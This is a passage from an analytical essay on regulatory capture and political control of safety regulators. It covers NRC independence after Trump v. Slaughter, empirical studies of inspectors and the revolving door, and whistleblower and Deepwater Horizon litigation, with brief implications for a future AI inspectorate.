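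The Energy Department, which promotes nuclear power, now works more closely with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Seth Cohen, one of the department's senior legal advisers, sits on a steering committee with the NRC's top staff official and its general counsel, who had just come from the Energy Department. The committee recommends changes at the NRC and presses the commissioners to act. Three current officials, speaking anonymously, told Camacho that the NRC makes major decisions only with the consent of the Energy Department or the White House. Two Energy Department officials said that Adam Blake, whom the administration had placed at the NRC, had not told commissioners how to vote on particular matters.

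David Wright, then the NRC's chairman, told senators that Cohen had said the agency would "sort of rubber-stamp" reactor designs that the Energy and Defense departments had already approved. Wright said he had objected. Another person familiar with the meeting told Camacho that Wright had misdescribed a proposal for the agencies to review designs at the same time. The NRC's January 2026 guidance lets its staff observe those departments' reviews and ask questions, but the NRC still decides whether to grant a commercial license.

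### Defenders and former chairs

The White House says that regulation has stifled nuclear power for decades. Ho Nieh, who became NRC chairman in January 2026, has promised that the agency "will not be an impediment to nuclear deployment" and denies that this means taking shortcuts. He told reporters in May that the ideas in the new rules had long been under discussion. In Nuclear News' *Nuclear EOs* (2026), an NRC official counted 33 rules in progress, compared with the usual three to six a year. The agency had also renewed one plant's license in less than 12 months.

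Nieh's career shows why it is hard to judge regulators by where they have worked. He spent more than 20 years at the NRC, including time as a resident inspector, before becoming a vice president of Southern Nuclear, which operates reactors. Three of the five current commissioners have worked in the nuclear industry, whereas only about a fifth of commissioners since 1975 had done so before they joined. One of the three, the Democrat Matthew Marzano, used to operate a reactor, which is useful experience for a nuclear regulator.

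Stein makes the best argument that the NRC was never fully independent. Presidents have always chosen commissioners to tighten rules, loosen them or stop particular projects, and Congress has also applied pressure. He cites Gregory Jaczko, whose four fellow commissioners complained to the White House in 2011 that he was intimidating staff. President Obama's aides eased him out months later instead of having him fired. Stein thinks the independence of the NRC's staff and of its Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of outside experts, matters as much as the commissioners' independence from politicians.

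Two former chairs who served under Obama objected to the changes. Allison Macfarlane said that an agency taking instructions from the White House and other departments was not independent, and that this affected public safety. Steve Burns thought White House review had made the NRC less transparent, though he called the January guidance a "good thing" and wanted to see how the agency would treat designs that other departments had approved. The former officials in Bowen and Ponangi's discussion feared Hanson's dismissal would make commissioners and staff more cautious about disagreeing. One saw no immediate threat to safety but expected problems later, after the people responsible had left government.

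The secrecy makes it hard to tell who is right. Commissioners used to explain their votes in writing. One participant expected that in future the public would see only the proposed and final rules, and that the voting records might stay closed for 20 years or more. If the White House removed a safety requirement from a draft, outsiders might never learn that the NRC had wanted it.

### Trump v. Slaughter

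Whether Trump could lawfully fire officials like Hanson depended on *Humphrey's Executor v. United States*, a 1935 precedent that let Congress protect the members of some commissions from removal. The Supreme Court overruled it by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* on June 29, 2026. Trump had fired Rebecca Slaughter, a member of the Federal Trade Commission, because her service did not fit his administration's priorities.

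Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to the president alone, so anyone who exercises that power on his behalf must be removable at will. He noted that the trade commission makes rules with the force of law, investigates companies and decides cases against them, and sues in federal court. He denied that independent agencies escape politics, arguing that freedom from the president often makes them more obedient to Congress. Justice Sotomayor wrote in dissent that the ruling gave the president "far greater power than ever before," as quoted in FedManager's *Supreme Court Narrows 90-Year-Old Limits on Presidential Removal Power*.

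The Court said it was not ruling on officials who were not before it, but its reasoning appears to cover the NRC, which writes and enforces binding rules. National Law Review's *Supreme Court Rules That Independent Agency Commissioners Can Be Terminated* (2026) lists the NRC among the agencies affected. On the same day, the Court treated the Federal Reserve as a special case because of its history, but the NRC has no comparable history. A commissioner who refuses to send a rule to the White House for review now risks dismissal.

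The NRC must still find "reasonable assurance of adequate protection" before it licenses a reactor, and courts can overturn a license that breaks the law, as The Regulatory Review's *The End of NRC Independence and the Future of Nuclear Safety* (2026) points out. But judges are not nuclear engineers, and they usually review a decision only after it is made. The law also requires operators to buy insurance, and the essay predicts that insurers will charge more when a company cannot show that it has analyzed its own risks. It argues that accidents have become more likely since the ruling unless others do more to prevent them. This is plausible, but nobody has yet measured it.

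The agency has kept up its pace since the ruling. In October 2026 it finalized a rule that lets applicants use test data from Energy and War Department reactor projects, though they must still meet the NRC's own requirements, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing Using DOE and DOW Reactor Test* (2026). In November the NRC (2026) issued its third construction permit of the year for an advanced reactor. On November 30 it licensed a uranium enrichment plant in Kentucky after 16 months, two months early, according to Freedom Bunker's *NRC Clears GLE’s Paducah Laser Enrichment Plant Two Months Early* (2026). The dates alone don't show whether the old reviews were wasteful or the new ones, done faster by a smaller staff, are less thorough.

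Two other November rules affect the checks on the agency's work:

- A rule of November 17 removes license renewals from the work that the commission must refer to its outside safety experts, and ends their regular reviews of its safety research. The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026) reports that it will take effect in February 2027 unless the agency receives significant objections. The panel's chairman supports the rule, but it narrows one of the safeguards that Stein wanted to protect.
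- A rule of November 3 sets strict deadlines for hearings in which outsiders challenge a license. It also ends the staff's duty to compile a file of documents for the parties, according to National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026). Challengers will have less time and probably less of the regulator's own information.

Some in Congress want to rebuild regulators' capacity as well as speed up their work. *House Passes Four Nuclear Bills, Advances Fuel Measures* (Keith, 2026) reported that in the same month the House passed bills to let the NRC pay certain career staff more and to make the Energy Department disclose more about the nuclear facilities it authorizes.

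### Why political control is not the same as capture

In Scientific American's *Killing a Nuclear Watchdog’s Independence Threatens Disaster*, three nuclear engineers called the February 2025 order "regulatory capture" by the president's office. "Political control" is more accurate, because voters can, at least in principle, remove a president who weakens nuclear safety, but they have no such power over a company. One of the former NRC officials also warned that a future president who disliked nuclear power could use the same powers against the industry.

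Firms can still influence a regulator through politicians. One person in the same discussion claimed that start-ups outside the NRC's process, and investors with access to the White House, were behind the 2025 orders. If so, this would be capture of the politicians above the regulator, similar to the oil industry's lobbying over MMS's budget. But this is only one person's account, and Carpenter and Moss would also require evidence that the resulting policy harmed the public.

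The two problems need different remedies. Protecting commissioners from dismissal would have done nothing about FirstEnergy's false statements, and better inspectors would not have saved Hanson's job. An agency can also have both problems at once, because a president who drives out experienced staff leaves it more dependent on companies for information, whatever he thinks of those companies.

*Slaughter* limits how Congress could design a federal AI regulator. An inspectorate that wrote binding rules for AI developers, ordered changes to their models and sued those that refused would have all three of the powers that Roberts listed. The president could fire its leaders at will, even if Congress set fixed terms and required technical qualifications. Congress might be able to protect the head of a body that only investigated and reported, because the Court distinguished powers of an "investigative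 and informative nature" from executive ones, though it did not say exactly where the line falls. Such a body could not stop a dangerous release. Congress may therefore be unable to give an AI inspectorate both enforcement powers and independence from the president.

It is also uncertain whether the ruling lets a president fire nonpolitical scientists, a question raised in WHYY's *Supreme Court takes sledgehammer to much of federal government’s regulatory structure*. An AI inspectorate would compete for staff with companies that pay far more, and job security is one of the few advantages a government can offer.

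Congress could still give an AI regulator specific duties that courts can enforce, require it to publish its findings and let outsiders sue when it fails to act. The ruling does not affect private plaintiffs or state attorneys general, who do not answer to the president. But a White House that told an AI inspectorate to leave a company alone could give federal prosecutors the same instruction, because the US attorney general answers to the president.

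## What statistical studies of inspectors and the revolving door show

The inquiries into MMS and the NRC found leniency in particular offices and decisions, but they could not show how common it was or how it related to inspectors' careers. Researchers can look for such patterns by comparing hundreds or thousands of decisions. Studies of offshore drilling and nuclear power have mostly examined the size of inspection teams, the violations that inspectors miss and companies' political spending. The better evidence on careers comes from studies of nursing homes, finance and patents.

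### Larger teams in the Gulf of Mexico

Inspectors in the Gulf told investigators that working in pairs would make it harder for operators to talk them out of a citation. This is difficult to test, because managers may send larger teams to platforms where they expect trouble. That may be why, in the Lake Jackson district, 14.6% of inspections by three people were followed within a year by a reported incident, such as a spill, fire or injury, compared with 7.5% of inspections by one person.

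Muehlenbachs, Staubli and Cohen (2013) used the weather to solve this problem in *The Impact of Team Inspections on Enforcement and Deterrence*. MMS planned each day's inspections before it knew where helicopters could fly. If high winds closed off part of the district, inspectors due to go there joined colleagues going elsewhere. Uneven wind across the district therefore made teams larger for reasons unrelated to the platforms they visited. The study covered 2,008 annual inspections in Lake Jackson between October 2003 and September 2010 and used 8 a.m. wind readings from five buoys. Wind on the day before or after an inspection had no relation to team size, which supports the method.

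An additional inspector led to about 0.25 more whole-facility shutdown orders per inspection. This is a very large effect, since the average was 0.034 orders per inspection. But the estimate is imprecise, and its standard error implies a 95% confidence interval from about 0.02 to 0.48. An ordinary regression that controls for the platform, the operator and the inspectors' experience, but does not use the weather, gives an effect of 0.034.

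An inspector who visits a platform alone orders 0.021 facility shutdowns on average. Joining an existing team instead would add 0.25 shutdowns by the weather-based estimate, or 12 times as many, but only 0.034 by the ordinary estimate, or about 1.6 times as many. The difference matters to an agency with few inspectors, because each inspector added to a team leaves one more platform without a visit.

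Most of the effect of larger teams on sanctions seems to have come from adding a third inspector. Some inspectors wanted to work in pairs, but adding a second inspector had no statistically significant effect on any type of sanction. Only 103 of the inspections involved three or more people, so the finding about the third inspector depends on a small part of the data.

The study does not show whether larger teams were stricter because they were harder to capture or simply because they found more violations. On a typical team visit, one inspector reads the paperwork while the others test safety devices. Bad weather elsewhere may also have given teams more time at each platform, which would exaggerate the effect of the extra person. Lake Jackson's platforms were more widely scattered than those of any other Gulf district, and the ordinary estimate for facility shutdowns was smaller across the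 whole Gulf, at 0.010. Muehlenbachs and colleagues also had no data on where inspectors worked before or after the job, so they could not test for revolving-door effects.

It is even harder to tell whether the extra sanctions prevented accidents. The weather-based estimate is that one more inspector reduced incidents by 0.12 per platform over the next 12 months. The average was only 0.11, so the estimate, taken literally, implies that one more inspector prevented more incidents than the average platform had. The margin of error is wide enough to include a substantial increase in incidents.

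### Inspectors who know the platform

Muehlenbachs, Staubli and Cohen (2013) also tested something closer to cultural capture in *The Effect of Inspector Group Size and Familiarity on Enforcement and Deterrence*. In October 2003 MMS closed its Corpus Christi office and moved that area's inspections to Lake Jackson. Before the closure, an inspector arriving at a platform in either office's area had visited it an average of 1.39 times in the past five years. Afterwards the average fell to 0.53, while in the rest of the Gulf it rose slightly.

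The study compared the combined district with the others over 21,689 inspections from 2000 to 2006. After the closure, orders to shut off a piece of equipment rose by 0.23 per inspection relative to the other districts, compared with an overall average of 0.37. This increase is consistent with inspectors going easy on people they know. Warnings and facility shutdowns did not change significantly.

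However, about three fifths of the raw difference came from a fall in the comparison group. Equipment orders per inspection rose from 0.38 to 0.46 in the combined district but fell from 0.42 to 0.29 in the other districts. If something else made the other districts more lenient after 2003, part of the estimated effect did not come from unfamiliar inspectors. Merging the offices could also have changed supervision or spread the stricter office's habits.

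The evidence on accidents is weak here too. Reported incidents rose in both groups the following year, but by less in the combined district. The paper describes this difference as significant in one passage but reports no significant effect in its introduction and conclusion. Operators reported these incidents themselves, and stricter reporting rules in 2006 increased the count. The 2015 revision of the team study left out the familiarity test, so these findings are a reason to try rotating inspectors but don't prove that rotation works.

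### What nuclear inspectors miss

The number of recorded violations depends on how many a company commits and how many the inspector finds and writes down:

recorded violations = actual violations × share detected and recorded

Suppose one plant commits five violations and its inspector records 80% of them, while another commits ten and its inspector records 40%. Both plants have four violations on file, though the second committed twice as many as the first.

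Feinstein (1989), in *The Safety Regulation of U.S. Nuclear Power Plants*, used data from more than 1,000 NRC inspections to try to separate how often violations occur from how often inspectors detect them. If one inspector consistently finds fewer violations than colleagues do at similar plants, poor detection is a likely explanation. His models also allow violations to persist between inspections, since a violation found this year may have been there last year.

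Feinstein used this approach to compare detection rates among inspectors and to examine whether undetected violations were related to abnormal occurrences, the more serious events at plants. This bears more directly on safety than a count of citations does. But nobody had an independent list of violations, so the estimates depend on the model's assumptions about plants and inspectors. The method also can't distinguish an inspector who overlooked a problem from one who saw it and kept quiet. Both seem possible at the NRC. POGO's *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996), a report by a campaigning watchdog group, cites a 1993 finding by the agency's inspector general that inspectors said they had been dissuaded from finding violations.

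### Political spending and nuclear oversight

A company can also influence inspections without dealing with inspectors. Gordon and Hafer (2005), in *Flexing Muscle*, argue that political spending shows a regulator how willing a company is to fight its decisions. An agency that expects a hard fight in Congress may leave that company alone, even if the company never asks for a favor.

They built a formal model of this idea, which predicts that large donors will comply less than small ones yet be monitored less, and that companies with publicly visible problems will cut their political spending. They compared NRC inspections of 63 privately operated nuclear plants with the parent companies' political spending, and found strong evidence for the first prediction and qualified support for the second.

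The first result is worrying because a sensible regulator would instead watch the less compliant plants more closely. It resembles what happened at MMS, where the industry often influenced the agency through elected politicians. Still, companies choose how much to spend, and those that spend heavily may differ in size, plant age or management. A study of 63 plants can control for only some of these differences. The study also concerns companies' political strength, so it doesn't support either hypothesis about inspectors' careers.

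### Inspectors who came from industry and inspectors who want to go there

Australian nursing homes provide some of the few data on both directions of the revolving door. Makkai and Braithwaite (1992), in *In and Out of the Revolving Door*, studied government inspectors and found that capture involved distinct attitudes that did not always go together: identifying with the industry, sympathizing with the difficulties homes had in meeting particular standards, and being reluctant to be tough.

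Inspectors who had been senior managers in the industry tended to have softer attitudes to enforcement. Past employment did not predict the other two kinds of capture, which were more common among inspectors who hoped to get a job in the industry. A rule that restricts hiring from industry would therefore miss inspectors whose sympathies come from hoping to work there.

But these attitudes and career paths explained little of how tough inspectors were. Muehlenbachs and colleagues cite the same study as finding that inspectors who identified with the industry were more likely to give homes good ratings. Both statements can be true if the effect was detectable but small. Inspectors may sympathize with the industry and still apply the standards, particularly if colleagues or written procedures constrain them.

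Tougher inspectors were also more likely to leave the agency over time. They may have left because employers valued them most, as the skill hypothesis would suggest, or out of frustration. Either way, an agency that loses its toughest inspectors will become more lenient even if those who stay don't change their behavior. Makkai and Braithwaite concluded that restricting movement between the agency and the industry was a flawed policy, because capture depends more on the situation than on a person's background. Their evidence supports this for nursing homes, where the attitudes and ambitions that inspectors reported were a poor guide to their work.

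### Evidence that job prospects make regulators tougher

The best support for the skill hypothesis comes from a study of lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), many of whom leave for private law firms that defend companies against the agency. In *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC’s Enforcement Outcomes?*, deHaan, Koh and colleagues (2014) asked whether lawyers who joined these firms had been more lenient than colleagues who did not. The published version, *The Revolving Door and the SEC’s Enforcement Outcomes*, follows the careers of 336 lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases about misleading accounts between 1990 and 2007.

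Lawyers who later joined defense firms had tended to be more aggressive. According to Treasury & Risk (2012), which reported on an early version of the study, they were more likely to refer cases to the Justice Department or name a chief executive as a defendant. The study mostly supports the skill hypothesis, although it found some evidence that lawyers sought favor with future employers.

The study's main weakness is that it starts with cases that reached court, so it would miss a lawyer who quietly dropped a case to please a law firm. Michael Smallberg, an investigator at POGO, told The New York Times that his group had found contacts between current and former SEC staff long before investigations reached court. Ability could also explain some of the result, if the best lawyers got the strongest cases and then the best jobs. Cox and Thomas (2019), in *Revolving Elites*, call the research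 to date inconclusive on whether staff moves have weakened the SEC's enforcement.

This result also has limited application to safety inspectors, because the SEC lawyers went to firms that sell legal defense, and such firms get more business when companies fear the SEC. An oil company gains nothing from a stricter inspector, except perhaps by hiring that person to help it pass inspections.

The lawyers' choice of private employers was also one-sided. Platt, in ProMarket, finds that lawyers do not move between the SEC and the leading firms that sue companies for shareholders, although those firms appear to earn about as much per lawyer as leading defense firms. In environmental law and civil rights, lawyers do seem to move between government and private enforcement. Outside litigators could therefore also hire people trained as regulators, which would weaken any incentive to please the industry.

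Bank regulation offers a broader but less direct test. In *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014) collected the career histories of more than 35,000 current and former regulators from résumés posted on a professional networking site. They compared job moves with how actively regulators in different states were penalizing banks. Moves into and out of regulation both increased when enforcement was intense, though moves out rose by much less. If regulators were trading leniency for jobs, one would expect more of them to leave for banks when enforcement was weak.

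Lucca and colleagues think this fits an explanation in which people learn about regulation while working in government and banks then pay for that knowledge, which strict enforcement makes more valuable. However, the study looks at flows of workers, not at how any one regulator treated a particular bank, so it could easily miss a few corrupt bargains. The sample also leaves out people who did not put their résumés online.

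The same data show why a ban on taking industry jobs could backfire. Chicago Booth's *How “Revolving Doors” between Banks and Regulators Could Improve Oversight* reports that 88% of those who started in regulation in 1988 were still there three years later, compared with 64% of those who started in 2008. The most educated tended to leave soonest. About 10% of the sample moved between regulation and industry each year, according to Cochrane (2014). An agency that barred its staff from industry jobs might keep them longer but struggle to recruit able people.

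### Evidence of favors for a future employer

Two studies that track decisions about individual companies found leniency. Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia (2016) studied credit analysts who left rating agencies to work for companies they had rated. Credit analysts work for private agencies, but like inspectors, they judge companies that might hire them. The study compared the analysts' ratings with other agencies' ratings of the same companies and found that the analysts inflated their future employers' ratings before changing jobs. It found no sign that they inflated the ratings of other companies.

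This design is strong because other agencies rated the same company at the same time, so their ratings can be compared with the analyst's. It does not prove that the analysts expected a reward. Some may have sincerely admired a company, rated it highly and then wanted to work there. Analysts who moved to companies they rated were also a select group, so we can't infer much about analysts in general from the size of the effect among them.

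Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018) found a similar pattern among examiners at the US Patent and Trademark Office. Examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them, and they extended much of this leniency to other firms that might have hired them. These patents also seem to have been worse, since later patents cited them less often. That makes it harder to argue that the examiners had merely recognized good applicants. However, applicants are not randomly matched with the examiners they later hire, and citations are a rough measure of a patent's quality.

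The table sorts the revolving-door studies by the hypothesis they favor.

| Study | People studied | Main finding | Favors | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| deHaan and colleagues | SEC lawyers | Those who later joined defense firms were more aggressive | Mostly skill | Only cases that reached court |
| Lucca and colleagues | Bank regulators | More movement both ways when enforcement was intense | Skill, indirectly | No data on treatment of individual banks |
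| Makkai and Braithwaite | Nursing-home inspectors | Job hopes predicted sympathy but little about enforcement | Neither clearly | Relies on stated attitudes |
| Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia | Credit analysts | Inflated ratings for future employers | Leniency | Only analysts who moved |
| Tabakovic and Wollmann | Patent examiners | More patents for future and possible employers | Leniency | Quality judged by citations |

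### Why the results conflict

The findings conflict partly because the studies measure different things. The SEC study measures how aggressive lawyers were in their cases, while the studies of analysts and examiners measure how they treated a particular employer. The same official could be aggressive in most cases but lenient toward a likely future employer, and only a study that looks at that employer separately would detect the leniency.

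The direction of movement also matters. Officials who come from industry bring expertise, friendships and habits with them, while those who hope to work there have a reason to please potential employers, even if they have spent their whole careers in government. A rule about job offers would not affect former industry employees who intend to stay at an agency until they retire, even if they made up two thirds of its staff. A single figure for how many officials pass through the revolving door combines these groups, so it predicts little about either.

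Enforcement counts are harder to interpret, because almost any number is consistent with both hypotheses. A former driller who issues more citations than other inspectors may know where to look, or he may be recording trivial violations to appear strict. One who issues fewer may be protecting old colleagues or solving problems without paperwork. Strict enforcement can also lower the count over time, because companies that expect a citation fix their equipment first. The fall in MMS citations between 2006 and 2008 is ambiguous for the same reasons.

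Counts are more informative when a second person judges the same thing. In the study of credit analysts, the other agencies' ratings provided that second judgment. A safety agency could arrange one deliberately by sending a second inspector, chosen at random, to repeat a small share of inspections soon after the first. If repeat inspections of one company consistently found more problems than its usual inspectors had recorded, that would be much better evidence of leniency than a low number of citations. Repeat inspections would not detect information capture if both inspectors relied on the same explanation from the company.

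The studies also measure different outcomes. A criminal referral, a credit rating and a shutdown order are all decisions by officials, and a change in any of them may not affect the public. Muehlenbachs and colleagues had to assume that the extra shutdowns were appropriate. The patent study also tested whether the lenient decisions were worse, and more studies of inspectors should do the same.

### How far finance and patents resemble rare catastrophes

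Patent examiners and credit analysts make many similar decisions, so researchers can detect even a slight bias by averaging them. Disasters are too rare for this. In an invented example, the Gulf has 3,000 platforms, and each normally has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a catastrophic accident in a year. Captured inspectors oversee half of the platforms, which doubles the chance there. The Gulf would then have about 0.45 catastrophes a year, two thirds of them on the platforms with captured inspectors. Even a researcher who knew exactly which inspectors were captured would need about 68 catastrophes, or about 150 years of data, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance.

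Researchers therefore have to study smaller events and hope that these share causes with the large ones. Sometimes they do, since a missed corrosion problem can be both a recorded violation and the start of an accident. But BP tracked minor injuries closely without learning much about the risk of a blowout, and an inspectorate could make the same mistake with citations. In many datasets, leniency toward missing handrails would count as much as leniency toward a faulty blowout preventer.

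Averages can also mislead when one decision matters much more than the others. Suppose an inspector is stricter than his colleagues in 99 cases but gives way in the hundredth, when a company wants to postpone an expensive shutdown. In patents, the gain from the 99 might outweigh the loss from one bad grant, but with a reactor or a deepwater well, the hundredth decision could do more harm than the others prevented. Evidence that the prospect of a private job raises average effort is therefore less reassuring for a safety regulator than for the SEC.

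However, patent examiners and credit analysts may have more freedom to do favors than safety inspectors. A generous rating looks much like an honest mistake, and the analyst will probably not suffer if the company later defaults. An inspector who ignores a dangerous valve might be responsible for someone's death, and could be in danger too on the next visit to the platform. Fear of an accident gives inspectors a reason to be strict, but that fear is weak when nobody expects an accident, as in the Gulf before 2010.

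The narrow finding about particular employers seems most likely to carry over to other inspectorates. The effect requires only that an official can identify a likely employer and has some discretion over how to treat it. Both conditions held when an MMS inspector visited a company's platforms four times while negotiating for a job there. They would be common at any inspectorate that oversees a handful of companies, as one for advanced AI would. Requiring officials to disclose job talks and withdraw from that company's cases would deal with the clearest conflict, but it would miss officials who only hope for an offer. Repeat inspections by someone with no such hopes could catch some of the remaining cases.

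## What lawsuits revealed and changed in offshore drilling

Agencies still have to enforce their own rules about job talks and repeat inspections. Before the Deepwater Horizon blowout, two men tried to enforce offshore rules through the courts instead. An MMS royalty auditor won a case that his own agency had refused to pursue. A former BP worker sued over a platform's safety documents and lost, largely because the regulator had sided with the company.

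### Suing on the government's behalf

Both men used the False Claims Act, which lets a private person sue a company for defrauding the federal government. The whistleblower files the complaint under seal, so the company does not see it, and gives the Justice Department the evidence. The department investigates and then takes over the case, leaves the whistleblower to pursue it alone, or asks the court to dismiss it. A company that loses can owe three times the government's loss, and the whistleblower receives between 15% and 30% of the recovery. In the 2007 report *Minerals Management Service*, Devaney credited joint investigations of such suits over royalties with recovering more than $568 million from 25 companies between 1998 and 2004.

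The auditor, Bobby Maxwell, was examining royalties paid by Kerr-McGee, which sold oil from federal leases in the Gulf to a company called Texon. Texon paid less than the market price and in return marketed the oil for free. Royalties are a share of the oil's value, and Maxwell concluded that Kerr-McGee had left out the value of Texon's services. He drafted orders demanding about $10 million, but MMS never issued them, and he sued in June 2004.

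Maxwell's managers argued, on the advice of Interior Department lawyers, that the rules accepted a price negotiated between two independent companies unless there was evidence of misconduct or bad faith. One manager compared the oil to a house that sells for $80,000 on a street where others sell for $120,000, which looks odd but doesn't prove misconduct. He said he had told the auditors to get more information from Kerr-McGee, but Devaney's investigators found no evidence that he had. One of Maxwell's colleagues thought the manager was asking for the impossible. Devaney concluded that Maxwell and other auditors who had sued either disagreed with management's decisions or did not know about other efforts to collect the money.

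A jury sided with Maxwell in January 2007 and put the unpaid royalties at $7,555,886. The trial judge then dismissed the case for lack of jurisdiction, but an appeals court revived it. Judge McConnell (2008) held in *United States ex rel. Maxwell v. Kerr-McGee Oil & Gas Corporation* that government auditors may sue over fraud they discover at work, provided the information is not already public. Kerr-McGee next argued that only MMS could decide whether it had broken its leases. Judge Blackburn (2009) replied in *Maxwell v. Kerr-McGee Chem Wrld, et al* that if this were true, whistleblower suits could not exist.

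In September 2010 the court ordered Kerr-McGee to pay $22.9 million (Vanderford, 2010, *Kerr-McGee Owes US $23M Over Royalty Shortage*). Anadarko, which had bought Kerr-McGee, eventually settled for $26 million without admitting wrongdoing. Westword's *Bobby Maxwell, fed whistleblower, earns $7.5 million in oil company battle* reports that the dispute took nine years and that the government kept more than $16 million.

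The verdict does not prove that MMS was captured, because the jury decided what Kerr-McGee had done, not why the agency allowed it. The managers may have misread their own rules. Either way, Maxwell had the right to sue, and his lawsuit corrected the mistake. His evidence came from the agency's own audit, so his case resembles the invented example in which inspectors detect violations and a litigator with access to their files acts on them. Maxwell may have lost his job for suing. According to Westword, MMS fired him shortly after his complaint became public. Devaney found no conclusive evidence that the agency had deliberately retaliated.

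Even a losing suit could change what the agency did. Two other auditors sued about two dozen companies over unpaid interest on late royalties that MMS had not billed. A court dismissed their case, but Project On Government Oversight's *Oil Companies Billed $66 Million In Late Interest Payments* says that the suits exposed the backlog and that MMS then billed the $66 million in interest.

Safety inspectors had no similar remedy. Blackburn explained that the Act covers debts a company already owes, such as royalties under a lease, but not penalties an agency might choose to impose. *Testimony of POGO's Danielle Brian*, given to Congress, describes an inspector who found a deepwater facility running days after he had ordered it to stop. His supervisor overruled him when he wanted to cite it again. The account comes from a campaign group and does not name the inspector. If it is accurate, he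 was in much the same position as Maxwell but could not have sued as Maxwell did, because the company did not yet owe a fine. Brian proposed paying whistleblowers whose information led to sanctions under the offshore drilling law. In July 2010 the House passed a bill to protect offshore workers who reported dangers, but the Senate did not pass it.

### Why Kenneth Abbott lost

Kenneth Abbott worked in the offices of BP's Atlantis, a floating production platform in the Gulf, from August 2008 to February 2009. He came to believe that BP lacked some of the documents it needed for the platform and that engineers had never approved many of the others. He sued on April 21, 2009, a day less than a year before the Macondo blowout. To turn a safety complaint into a claim about money, he argued that BP had falsely certified to the government that it was following the rules. After the blowout, the environmental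 group Food & Water Watch joined his suit, and they also asked the court to stop production at Atlantis, according to the law firm Liskow (2017).

Abbott's complaint led the Interior Department to begin a review of the platform within weeks, and members of Congress pressed for answers. In 2011 the department reported that Abbott's claims about false submissions were unfounded and that it had no grounds to suspend operations. The trial court let the case continue into discovery but ruled for BP in 2014.

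The appeal depended on whether the alleged falsehoods were material, meaning capable of influencing the government's decision to pay or collect money. In 2016 the Supreme Court had said that if the government keeps paying a company it knows has broken a requirement, that is strong evidence the requirement was not material. Judge Haynes (2017), in *Abbott v. BP Exploration & Production*, applied the same reasoning to permission to operate. The Interior Department had investigated Abbott's allegations thoroughly and let Atlantis keep running, and she called that decision "strong evidence" against him. An Interior official had testified that the department would not have approved Atlantis without BP's certifications, but the court did not think that was enough.

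The result is reasonable if the department's investigation was sound. Haynes did not examine whether the investigators were independent of the industry or knew enough to judge the drawings, and under her reasoning a captured regulator's approval could count just as heavily against a whistleblower. Capture is not an especially likely explanation here, because the department finished its report after the blowout, when it had good reason to look tough on BP. This risk is greater at an agency that has not recently had a scandal.

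The court also rejected the claim under the offshore drilling law. The plaintiffs had named people whom a spill at Atlantis could hurt, including the operator of a Louisiana shrimp business. Haynes held that a spill could also hurt millions of others who lived or worked near the Gulf, so none of the people named had the individual injury that federal courts require. Under that ruling, the shrimper could sue BP only after a spill had damaged his business.

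Six months later, the same appeals court overturned a $663 million verdict against a maker of highway equipment because the government had known of the allegations and kept paying (JD Supra). Another lawyer, Witek, says a growing number of courts give weight to an agency's decision not to act. Kerr-McGee had also argued that MMS's knowledge should defeat Maxwell's claim. Blackburn called this argument "specious at best," but Maxwell might have found it harder to win after 2016.

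### The New Orleans litigation

The blowout led to about 3,000 lawsuits with more than 100,000 named claimants. In August 2010 a judicial panel sent most of the federal cases to Judge Carl Barbier in New Orleans. BP agreed to settle with two large groups of private plaintiffs in 2012, and Barbier tried the main questions of fault without a jury the following year.

In *Findings of Fact and Conclusions of Law*, issued on September 4, 2014, Judge Barbier of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana found that BP had caused the spill through gross negligence and willful misconduct. He assigned 67% of the fault to BP and 30% to Transocean, according to vLex's *Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill Legal Update*, and the remaining 3% to Halliburton. He considered Transocean and Halliburton merely negligent.

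The finding of gross negligence raised the maximum penalty under the Clean Water Act from $1,100 to $4,300 per barrel spilled. In January 2015 Barbier ruled that 3.19 million barrels had reached the Gulf, excluding the oil BP had captured, so the maximum was $13.7 billion instead of $3.5 billion.

BP had already agreed, in November 2012, to plead guilty to 14 criminal counts, including a felony count of neglect for each of the 11 deaths and another for obstructing Congress by understating how fast the well was leaking. It also agreed to pay $4 billion, and a judge accepted the plea in January 2013. Transocean pleaded guilty to a misdemeanor and paid $400 million, plus a $1 billion civil penalty. Halliburton admitted destroying computer simulations of the cement job and was fined $200,000, the maximum for the offense.

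BP and the government reached a civil settlement in 2015, which also resolved the claims of Alabama, Florida, Louisiana, Mississippi and Texas. The U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. and Five Gulf States Reach Historic Settlement with BP* describes it as the largest the department had ever made with a single entity. The total of up to $20.8 billion breaks down as follows:

| Purpose | Amount |
|---|---|
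| Clean Water Act penalties, and the offshore regulator's own penalties | $5.5 billion |
| Damage to natural resources, including $1 billion already promised | $8.1 billion |
| Natural damage that becomes known later | up to $700 million |
| Cost of assessing the damage | $350 million |
| Response costs, lost royalties and a False Claims Act investigation | $250 million |
| Economic claims of the five states | $4.9 billion |
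| Economic claims of local governments | up to $1 billion |

BP's $5.5 billion Clean Water Act penalty was 40% of the maximum, but far more than the regulator could have imposed. The regulator's fines were capped at $35,000 a day per violation, so a violation that lasted all 87 days of the spill would have cost BP about $3 million.

Prosecutors had much less success against individuals, and nobody went to prison. They charged Donald Vidrine and Robert Kaluza, BP's two senior men on the rig, with manslaughter over the 11 deaths. Courts threw out some of those counts, and prosecutors dropped the rest in December 2015. Vidrine pleaded guilty to a pollution misdemeanor and received ten months' probation. A jury acquitted Kaluza of the same charge in February 2016. Another jury acquitted David Rainey, a BP vice president, of lying to investigators about the size of the leak. Kurt Mix, a BP engineer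 who had deleted text messages, and Anthony Badalamenti, the Halliburton manager responsible for deleting the simulations, each got probation for a misdemeanor.

These outcomes partly reflect how many people contributed to the accident. It is easier to prove that a company made a series of reckless decisions than to prove beyond reasonable doubt that one man on the rig committed a crime. The outcomes also mean that the managers who set the budget and schedule faced no personal criminal penalty for the blowout.

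### What discovery added

The parties to the New Orleans litigation could compel each other to produce evidence, a power the National Commission lacked. By the end of 2012 they had taken 311 depositions and produced about 90 million pages. Some of this evidence showed what BP's staff had thought of their own work.

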